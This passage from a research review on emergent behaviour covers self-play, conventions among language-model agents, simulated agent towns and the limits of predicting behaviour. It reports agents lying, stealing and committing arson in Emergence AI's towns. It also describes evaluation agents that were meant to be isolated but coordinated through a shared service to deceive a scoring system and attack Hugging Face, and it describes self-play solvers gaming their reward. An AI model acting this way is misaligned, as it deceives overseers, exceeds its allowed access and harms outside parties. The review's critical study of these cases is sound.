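The designers didn't specify these strategies, but their choices determined how many of them appeared. Baker and colleagues found that agents usually went through more stages when the world varied from one episode to the next. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared even with one agent on each side and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, larger teams reached four stages and single agents only two. In most of the worlds where agents stopped at two stages, the hiders carried boxes around as shields instead of building shelters.

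The amount of experience in each training update also mattered. The default update used 64,000 short stretches of play, and agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, somewhat later than the stage-by-stage account suggests. Halving the update size barely changed the number of episodes they needed, but with updates of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged. A laboratory using updates of 16,000 could therefore have run the same game and concluded that competition doesn't lead to tool use.

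Some design choices that look minor had large effects. Agents needed far more experience to learn when each had its own locks instead of sharing them with its team. During training, a separate network estimated how well each agent was likely to do, and its input covered the whole world, including what walls hid from the agents. When this input was limited to what the agents could see, they never got beyond using ramps with the same amount of computation.

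Changing the reward could also produce behaviour quite different from what the researchers intended. In one variant, seekers earned points by collecting food, and hiders lost points whenever seekers collected it. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. In another variant, hiders earned extra reward for eating food that kept reappearing in different places near the centre. When the sides of this feeding area were a fifth as long as those of the play area, the hiders built a fort big enough to cover all of it. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

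The hide-and-seek agents learned to use boxes through competition, without the designers having to decide in advance which kinds of novelty were interesting. Baker and colleagues trained other agents with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely encountered, which did require that decision. Those agents moved boxes a lot if the program tracked only where the boxes were, but much less if it tracked a fuller description of the world.

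### Building shelters without learning to build

If hiders had learned a general building skill, it should have helped them with other building tasks. Baker and colleagues tested this with five tasks in the same simulated world, comparing agents that had played hide-and-seek with agents trained to seek novelty and agents that started from scratch.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at counting boxes that had moved out of sight. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and ended up no better at it, even though hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. On the tasks that involved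 moving objects, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the game to be reused in training elsewhere. They also think that this world allows only a limited range of strategies, and that agents probably wouldn't get past the sixth stage, where the sequence stopped in the experiment. They still see the results as a sign that competition in a richer world could lead to open-ended growth in complexity.

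### Language models that play against themselves

Researchers who apply self-play to language models usually care less about the game than about whether playing it improves performance on other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker and a simple negotiation game, with the game program determining the winner. Training included no mathematics problems, but the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Training on poker alone raised the score to 43.4%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%.

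Training against a fixed opponent was less useful than self-play. A model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, went from losing every game to winning 62.5% of them, but its progress levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model won 50–52% of its games against a version of itself from 16 training steps earlier, so its opponent was always about equally strong.

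Self-play can also fail if the training method ignores who moves first. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good moves. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the average for the same side in the same game. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

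The improvements were smaller for models that had already had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained on reasoning problems gained 1.4. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, although the results don't rule out new ones. A cleaner test would start from an untrained model. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes an early attempt in which one randomly initialised network writes small computer programs and another learns to predict their output. As training progressed, the networks discovered recognisable mathematical sequences and began to learn patterns from their input without needing further weight updates.

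In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make it easier to separate the effects of self-play and imitation. They used language models to write 26 new games, checked each one against a second, independently written version, and added them to the three games from SPIRAL. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games, which raised its average score on 13 tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%. Across the four models they tested, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

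A greater variety of games helped, as varied worlds had in hide-and-seek. With the same amount of play, the model scored 59.1% after training on four families of games and 63.5% after training on 23. But this comparison covered only the imitation stage, so it doesn't show that variety makes self-play more productive.

### When a model writes its own questions

In another form of self-play, one copy of a model, the questioner, writes questions and another, the solver, answers them. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the questioner tries to minimise the reward that the solver tries to maximise. A questioner could do this by asking impossible questions, so other systems reward it for questions of intermediate difficulty. R-Zero, a 2025 system, has the solver answer each question several times and treats the most common answer as correct.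 The questioner gets the highest reward when about half of the answers match it, and the solver trains on questions in this middle range.

R-Zero's gains didn't last when Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base in *Questioning the Questions*. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by the third round, but by the tenth it was 11.6 points below its starting score. A stronger model judged 76.5% of the questions valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. Of the questions R-Zero selected for training in the fifth round, just 28% were valid. The selection rule probably made the problem worse, because a question with missing or contradictory information can divide the solver's answers just as a hard one does.

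Li, Huang and colleagues also found that the questions had become repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalised questions with similar wording, but the questioner could avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same problem. The researchers trained the solver to reject invalid questions and used a fixed copy of the original model to look for repeats. With these changes, performance was still improving in the tenth round and ended 5.8 points above the starting level. The solver first learned to recognise invalid questions from a stronger model's labels, so the remedy wasn't entirely self-contained.

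In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rewards for answers matter more than the selection of training questions. A questioner wrote short Python programs, and a solver predicted their output. A filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three reward combinations tested. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations tested.

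The failures had two causes. Some solvers earned reward when their own answers agreed, and they learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Other solvers earned reward for matching the program's actual output, but the questioner produced programs whose output could change from one run to the next, so there was no stable answer to learn. In a small artificial language where every program has only one output, solvers trained on actual outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter, while those trained on agreement still got worse.

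Ordinary tests could also miss the start of a collapse. During training, the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 when Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that should have failed the filter. Accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind collapsed only when they let through 40%.

Games avoid part of this difficulty because their rules determine who has won. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that self-play on written questions loses variety so early because it lacks such rules. But reliable checking isn't enough. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every proof, and the questioner still drifted towards convoluted problems that were hard to solve but taught the solver little. Late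 in training, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% in the original set.

To remedy this, they had the questioner write a simpler problem related to each one the solver hadn't yet solved, and had another copy of the model score it for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights solved more of the 3,323 problems than a 671-billion-weight model did with four attempts at each. The scoring raised the projected final success rate only modestly, from 65.5% to 67.1%, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. When they removed the scoring and also stopped basing new problems on unsolved ones, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

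Not every system declines as quickly as R-Zero. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies the idea to models that also process images, average accuracy was still rising after five rounds. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models that learned to use a search engine peaked within about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. Stopping the questioner's training doesn't solve the problem. When Bailey and colleagues did this, the questioner's problems stayed reasonable, but the solver soon mastered them and had fewer left to learn from.

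## What emerges when many language-model agents interact?

Groups of language-model agents can settle on shared conventions, fall into lasting conflict or divide up work, even when nobody has told them to. Unlike in self-play, where interaction changes a model's weights, the weights stay fixed in the experiments below, so any new behaviour has to come from what the agents see, remember and do to each other. This is hard to study mainly because agents running on the same model tend to act alike anyway, which can easily look like coordination.

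### Agreeing on a name

The cleanest experiments use a naming game. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested groups of 24 agents running the same model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five rounds, with its own choice, its partner's choice, the result and its score. The prompt didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population, and the points for each round depended only on whether the current pair matched.

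Agents start with no memories, so early matches are rare. Once a few agents happen to favour the same letter, choosing it earns points more often than choosing any other, and more agents adopt it. With three of the four models, the whole population was using a single letter by round 15. Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

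It isn't very surprising that the agents agreed on something, because the points for matching already push them towards agreement, much as the rule about staying close already pushed the boids towards a flock. A simple mathematical model of the game, with no language model in it, follows nearly the same curve. The agents also played only indirectly. The researchers asked each model to predict a player's next move, and the program then treated the prediction as the move.

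### A preference that appears only with experience

Some letters won much more often than others, though each should have won about equally often if all were equally attractive. The favourites also differed between models. Some of these preferences came from the individual agents. When the list covered the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start, and so did the group. But groups also had favourites when their members had no preference at the start.

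To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the game to two letters, Q and M. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agents with no memories chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one round, agents nearly always kept their letter if it had succeeded and switched if it had failed. Averaged over the four possible histories, they still chose M about half the time (48.7%).

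By the third round, agents no longer treated the two letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, the agent chose Q only 45% of the time, rather than the 85% expected if it treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 56.3%. This small bias grows because agents with more experience play M more often, which makes their partners more likely to succeed with M and keep playing it.

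Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias can emerge among agents that have no individual bias, but the agents are unbiased only when their memories are empty. The researchers found the tilt towards M in a single agent's policy by giving that agent the short histories it was most likely to have. Interaction between agents creates these histories and then amplifies the tilt. Ordinary tests of a model in isolation would miss the tilt because they rarely include a record of failed attempts to match someone else.

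### How many dissenters it takes

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions. They filled every agent's memory with rounds in which everyone had played the same letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. A convention counted as overturned when 95% of recent interactions succeeded with the new letter.

The share of dissenters needed for this ranged from 2% to 67% of the population. The low figure comes from Llama-3-70B-Instruct in populations of 48, where 2% is about one agent. The high figure, a majority, comes from Llama-2-70b-Chat. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. It also took more dissenters to dislodge the letter that a population would have favoured anyway. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any dissenters.

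Therefore, no single critical mass applies to language-model agents in general. A developer would have to test the specific model and convention to learn how easily a few compromised agents could redirect a group.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

Agents can also converge without any reward for matching. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment that Giordano De Marzo and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and their instructions didn't mention following the majority.

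Most of the ten models tended to adopt the more popular option anyway, so small leads often grew until everyone agreed. De Marzo and colleagues found that a single number captures the difference between models. They call it the majority force, and it measures how strongly the majority attracts an agent. The same mathematics describes a ferromagnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest while random disturbances knock some out of line. If the majority force is weak, a large group becomes exponentially unlikely to reach full agreement.

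More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups. The largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to today's limit.

De Marzo warns that individually well-behaved agents could settle into a harmful state through conformity alone. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because neither option was better than the other. An agent with a reason to prefer one option might resist the majority. De Marzo also describes the result as a basic ingredient of cooperation, but says it doesn't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

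### Five towns with the same rules

Emergence AI, a company that builds agent systems for businesses, ran a much less controlled experiment in the spring of 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations and ten resident agents, each with a name, a role and lasting memories. The agents could use more than 120 tools, including ones for sending messages, publishing blog posts and proposing laws. A proposal passed if 70% voted for it.

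Agents constantly lost energy and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which they earned mainly by persuading their neighbours to vote them a grant. They could also punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

The researchers ran five copies of the town for 15 days. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The crime figures below count successful punches, thefts and arsons, and come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account of the experiment. The last column counts lies that Akkil and colleagues confirmed against the town's records.

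| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

The Grok agents started fighting within hours and were all dead in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but neglected to keep themselves alive and died within seven days. The Claude agents passed laws from the first day, including a tax on inactivity. They cast 98% of their votes in favour, and Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping.

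The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when records showed it still had some. The count is inflated because a plea to five neighbours counted as five lies. Akkil and colleagues estimate that all 29 messages flagged in the Claude town, including 11 from experiments that the agents had announced as experiments, came from about six episodes.

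### How much the town experiment can support

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town "several times" but report only one representative run of each. They say the overall outcome was consistent across runs, but they don't say how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied. Because the ten residents of a town influence each other, each run provides one observation of a town rather than ten observations of a model. The researchers make no statistical claims about which models are better and no causal claims about the models.

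Published crime counts also disagree:

| Town | Company's count | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 683 | 1,018 |
| Grok | 183 | 204 and 414 |
| Mixed | 352 | 237 and 600 |

The largest figure in each row comes from a language model that Akkil and colleagues used to label every action. The model counted failed attempts, suspected lies and diary entries that mentioned a crime, so its counts should be higher. The company's figure for Grok is at least consistent with *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, an article in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz that lists 71 thefts, 6 arsons and 106 assaults, for a total of 183. Moneywise gives 204 without a breakdown.

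The counts for the mixed town are harder to reconcile. Akkil and colleagues count 237 violations, fewer than the company's 352 crimes, even though their broader definition includes at least one act of intimidation, which the company's definition leaves out. They also attribute 28 arsons to one agent, Flora, in one passage and 56 in another. Neither account explains these differences, which are too small to affect the contrast between a town with no crimes and one with hundreds, but rule out precise comparisons.

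The prompts partly explain why there was so much crime, because they already included violence. Every agent had a need for "influence", and its instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, though they also described violence as criminal. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist was told to take what it could. The differences between towns are better evidence that something besides the prompts affected behaviour, because all five towns had the same prompts. However, the Grok agents ran on a version of their model without a separate reasoning stage.

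Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Verdict, a business news site, its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the results to argue that agent systems need an extra safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system obeys certain rules. The results may still be right, and the company released its prompts and logs so that others can check them. But an independent group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the results.

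### Did the mixed town change its residents?

The company's most widely repeated claim is that agents behave differently when they live among agents that use other models. Akkil and colleagues compared the share of each model's actions that broke the rules:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
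| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They call the change normative drift, and argue that safety depends on the whole population as well as on the model. For Claude, the evidence is three of the 4,122 actions that one agent, Kade, took in the mixed town. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent broke no rules. Kade's behaviour is a real change from the Claude town, where nobody burned anything down, but retaliation against an arsonist is weak evidence that Claude agents absorbed their neighbours' norms.

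The fall in Grok's rate is much larger and is reassuring, but it has several possible explanations. Grok's rate covers ten roles over about four days in the Grok town, and three roles over a longer period in the mixed town. In the Grok town, the fighting started when the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator, who hit back at once. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent played the mediator. The Grok agents may have been calmer there because of their neighbours' norms, or because fewer of their neighbours hit back. Comparing the same three characters in both towns would help, and assigning models to roles at random over many runs would help more.

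Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. The third committed only three, although it was the conflict mediator. So neither the model nor the role predicts an individual agent's conduct very well, and interactions between particular agents probably mattered a lot.

In Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, Akkil proposes that behaviour spreads between agents by contagion, so that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and crimes spread the same way. This is plausible, but agents in the same place also react to the same events, which would make their actions cluster even without imitation.

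Emergence AI released a second experiment in September 2026, with staged emergencies such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports a 16-day trial with seven identical worlds, each run by different models, whereas *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) counts eight simulations. According to the company, agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide their activities and developed a language that observers found hard to follow. In one scenario, agents believed false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

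Staging the emergencies is an improvement because the experimenters know when each one began and can look for changes afterwards. But Barkley doesn't say how many runs or incidents there were, or describe a version of the worlds without the emergencies. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell which behaviour the emergencies caused.

### A large network with little social influence

If interacting with each other readily changed agents, the effect should be visible on Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tests for this effect there. It defines socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with other agents. This excludes changes that would have happened anyway through the agent's own drift or outside events.

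The researchers checked whether posts across the network became more similar in meaning and whether individual agents adapted to the society around them. They found no robust socialisation. The agents posted and replied constantly but had little lasting effect on each other.

This explanation is compatible with the naming game. An agent in that game had only a few options, saw the result of every choice and could refer to its recent history. A post on an open network may have no consequences for an agent, and the agent may not remember what it read. The residents of the simulated towns fall somewhere in between. They had long memories, and their neighbours could rob them or vote to give them a grant. If this explanation is right, the number of agents matters less than whether each agent remembers what the others did and has something to gain or lose from it.

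### Telling coordination from copies acting alike

Ten copies of a model that receive the same message will often react in the same way, so similar behaviour doesn't show that they influence each other. A control with shuffled partners can separate influence from similarity that would occur anyway. The researcher records many groups and assembles artificial groups from agents that never interacted. The artificial groups keep the effects of the shared model, the instructions and the usual course of the task, but lose the effects of particular partners. If real groups score no higher than artificial ones on a measure of coordination, the measure has picked up something other than coordination.

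The measure also has to distinguish agents that duplicate each other from agents that complement each other. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used information decomposition for this. Suppose A and B are the actions of two agents, and Y is what the group does next. The information that A and B together provide about Y splits into four parts:

I(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S

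R is redundancy, the information available from either agent alone. U_A is the information available only from A, and U_B is the information available only from B. S is synergy, the information available only from both together.

If A and B are always identical and Y copies them, knowing either agent is enough to predict Y, so all the information is redundant. The EQU function from the Avida experiment, which tests whether A and B match, is the opposite case. When A and B are independent coin tosses, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict whether they match, but knowing both determines the answer, so all the information is synergistic. A population that has agreed on a letter in the naming game is highly redundant, since one agent's choice reveals everyone's. Its members share a convention but don't have different jobs.

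*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a guessing game in which Riedl tested groups of ten agents. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know how many others there were. They learned only whether their combined guess was too high or too low. Identical agents are at a disadvantage in such a game. If the total is 20 too high and all ten lower their guesses by 5, the total ends up 30 too low, and they may then overshoot in the other direction.

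One version of the game had plain instructions, another gave each agent a different persona, and a third told the agents to think about what the others might do. With plain instructions, the groups showed strong synergy over time but little alignment towards the common goal. Personas made the agents differ from each other in stable ways. Telling the agents to think about the others produced groups with both differences and alignment.

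Success was associated with having both synergy and redundancy (interaction coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), but neither predicted it alone. This makes sense if a group needs both a common aim and different contributions to it. The statistical result is fairly modest and comes from one simple game, and Riedl measured synergy and redundancy rather than setting them directly. But Riedl varied the instructions at random, so the experiment gives better evidence about their effect than observations of a single town could. Groups with plain instructions also had high synergy scores, so a high score isn't enough to call a group coordinated.

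### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of them found that they could leave messages for each other through a shared service, and they began working together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

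About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many of those that first looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They shared an interest in getting a passing score anyway, and their joint projects to deceive the scoring system grew into an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

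The agents coordinated as well as acting alike. One became an organiser and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Others passed work on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a task that originated with this organiser. The agents also developed norms for pausing or vetoing work. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group, and METR concludes that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

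No designer specified the message board, the organiser or the division of labour, so this case fits the definition of emergent behaviour better than most of the laboratory cases. It is also "knowledge-in" emergence, because the models may have learned these ways of organising work from their training text.

METR's evidence is unusually direct because it includes about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. However, METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse this material. Some communication was missing from the data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that any removal important to its conclusions is marked. There was also no comparison group of agents that had the same impossible tasks but could not communicate, so it is unclear how much of the cheating came from the tasks and how much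 from contact between agents.

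## Can behaviour be predicted from the primitives, or primitives chosen for a behaviour?

No general method can predict everything a system will do from its rules. But people can often predict a summary of its behaviour, and in some simple cases they can choose rules that produce the summary they want. Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, call predicting behaviour from rules the forward problem and finding rules that produce a desired behaviour the inverse problem. Agent designers face the inverse problem because they set the parts and rules directly but can only influence what emerges from them.

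### Why nobody can decide the fate of every Life pattern

One forward question about the Game of Life is whether a pattern will eventually die out. Running the game settles this if every cell dies or the pattern starts to repeat. But a pattern that has done neither after a million ticks might die at the next tick or go on forever.

No method can decide, for every Life pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Gliders can be combined into a general-purpose computer, so in principle a Life pattern can run any given program and erase itself completely if the program finishes. Such a pattern dies out only if its program stops. A method that decided the fate of every pattern would therefore also decide whether any given program stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no method solves it for all programs.

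A common version of the proof starts from the assumption that there is a program H that always correctly reports whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then use H to write another program, D, which reads a program's text and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs for ever if H reports that the program would stop, and stops if H reports that it would run for ever. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if H reports that D stops, and stops if H reports that D runs for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

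The proof rules out a method that works for every pattern on an unlimited grid, but many individual patterns are easy to predict. A lone glider in empty space, for example, never dies. A finite grid has a finite number of states, so every run on it must eventually repeat, and a computer with enough time could determine the outcome of any pattern. The same applies to agents, since real computers have finite memory. But a grid of 20 × 20 cells has about 2.6 × 10^120 states, so finiteness helps little in practice.

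Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, remark that decades of study have produced almost no theorems that limit Life's eventual behaviour. They also show that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether any surroundings can turn one pattern into another that fills the same region. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems.

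Mathematicians can still prove particular facts about the long run. In 1972, Conway offered $50 to anyone who settled whether some pattern has a predecessor one tick back but none two ticks back. A member of an online Life forum found such a pattern in 2016. Salo and Törmä then proved that for every number n, some pattern can appear n ticks after the start but never later.

Gan, Li and Zhu (2026), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, found two finite patterns that can each appear arbitrarily late. No state of the grid containing both can appear arbitrarily late, however far apart the two patterns are. One pattern can only come from earlier states with a long vertical stripe of particular cell values. The other is the same pattern rotated 90 degrees, so it needs a horizontal stripe. Far enough back, the stripes would have to cross, and they require different values in the same cell.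 Two steps of the proof rely on computer checks.

### When every step has to be computed

A computer can always answer many questions, but perhaps only by going through every step. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram used the term "computationally irreducible" for systems whose behaviour can't be worked out by a short cut. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that finding such a system's state after a million steps requires computing all million. The idea is close to Bedau's weak emergence, which also depends on the lack of a short cut.

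Wolfram studied cellular automata, systems of cells that all follow the same local rule, as in Life. The simplest he studied have a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some quickly settle into a fixed or repeating pattern. Others produce patterns that look random, or structures that travel and collide.

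Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the complicated rules are irreducible. He also suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are hard to model. But irreducibility is difficult to prove. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can run any computation.

### Predicting a summary instead

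Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that Wolfram's pessimism assumes people want to predict every detail, when a summary is usually enough. So they looked for coarse-grained versions of the 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks of equal length, replaced each block with a summary value, and searched for a new rule that updates the summaries without using the original cells. They accepted a new rule only if it gave exactly the right summaries for every possible starting row.

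Their best example is rule 146, whose patterns look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise 0. The summary divides the row into blocks of three cells and gives a block the value 1 only if all three cells are 1.

```
          cells under rule 146       summary
start     000 111 111 111 000       0 1 1 1 0
tick 1    001 011 111 110 100
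tick 2    010 001 111 100 010
tick 3    101 010 111 010 101       0 0 1 0 0
```

Three ticks of rule 146 always change the summary in the same way as one tick of rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. This is because rule 146 can produce three 1s in a row only where there were five in a row one tick earlier, and therefore nine in a row three ticks earlier. Those nine cells are three full blocks side by side. Rule 128 is easy to predict because every solid stretch of 1s shrinks from both ends at a constant rate.

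The summary counts the blocks 000 and 101 both as 0, so it leaves out the random-looking activity at the edges. Two runs of rule 146 that start with a few different cells can differ over an ever wider area, but if their starting summaries match, all their later summaries match too.

Rule 184, a crude model of traffic, can be summarised in a way that might be useful. Each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and counted the cars in each pair, which let them follow empty road, flowing traffic and jams without tracking individual cars.

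They found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They couldn't find one for the other 16, which include rule 30, and don't know whether more computing power would help. This is a weaker answer to Wolfram than it may seem, because most of these rules haven't been proved irreducible. Rule 110 has been, but the only predictable summary they found for it is trivial. It records where the sequence 01010 fills a block, and since rule 110 never produces that sequence, the summary is 0 everywhere after the start. They also built an irreducible system with a useful predictable summary by running rules 110 and 128 side by side, but the summary ignores rule 110.

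Asking for less detail doesn't always make a question easier. No general method can determine whether a pattern in the Game of Life will die out, even though the answer is only yes or no. Even when some summary of a system's behaviour can be predicted, it is useful only if it contains what someone needs to know.

### Measuring whether a summary is enough

A good summary should give the same result whether someone updates the full system and then summarises it, or summarises it first and then updates the summary. Li and colleagues measure the difference between the two results with the closure error:

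ε = sup_x ‖π(D(x)) − Ψ(π(x))‖

Here x is a detailed state of the system, D updates it, π turns it into a summary, and Ψ is a proposed rule for updating summaries. π(D(x)) is the result of updating the state and then summarising it, while Ψ(π(x)) is the result of summarising first and then updating the summary. The bars stand for the distance between these two results, and "sup" means the largest distance over all states.

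In the rule 146 example, D is three ticks of rule 146, Ψ is one tick of rule 128, and ε is 0. The error is large if we summarise a Life pattern by its number of live cells. Three live cells in an L shape become four at the next tick, while three cells far apart all die, so any rule that predicts the next count from the current count alone is wrong by at least 2 in one of these cases.

When the closure error is zero, each summary leads exactly to the next, so predictions stay exact over any number of steps, but small one-step errors can accumulate. A low error also doesn't show that a summary is useful. If the summary of every state is 0 and the rule always predicts 0, the error is zero, but the summary gives no information about the system. The error can also be large because of states the system never reaches in practice, since the formula takes the worst case. Nobody can list all the possible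 states of a trained agent, so researchers can only estimate its error from the states they observe.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

The choice of summary was also central to a long dispute over language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed 137 examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys the debate that followed. In a typical case, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, so part of the apparent suddenness may come from having no models in between.

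In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of five tokens right with probability p^5. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the exact-match score rises from 3% to 59%. The effect is stronger for longer answers:

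| Accuracy per token | Five tokens all right | Twenty tokens all right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% |

If a model's accuracy per token rises in equal steps, the share of its twenty-token answers that are entirely correct stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the improvement in OpenAI's GPT-3 models looked smooth and predictable.

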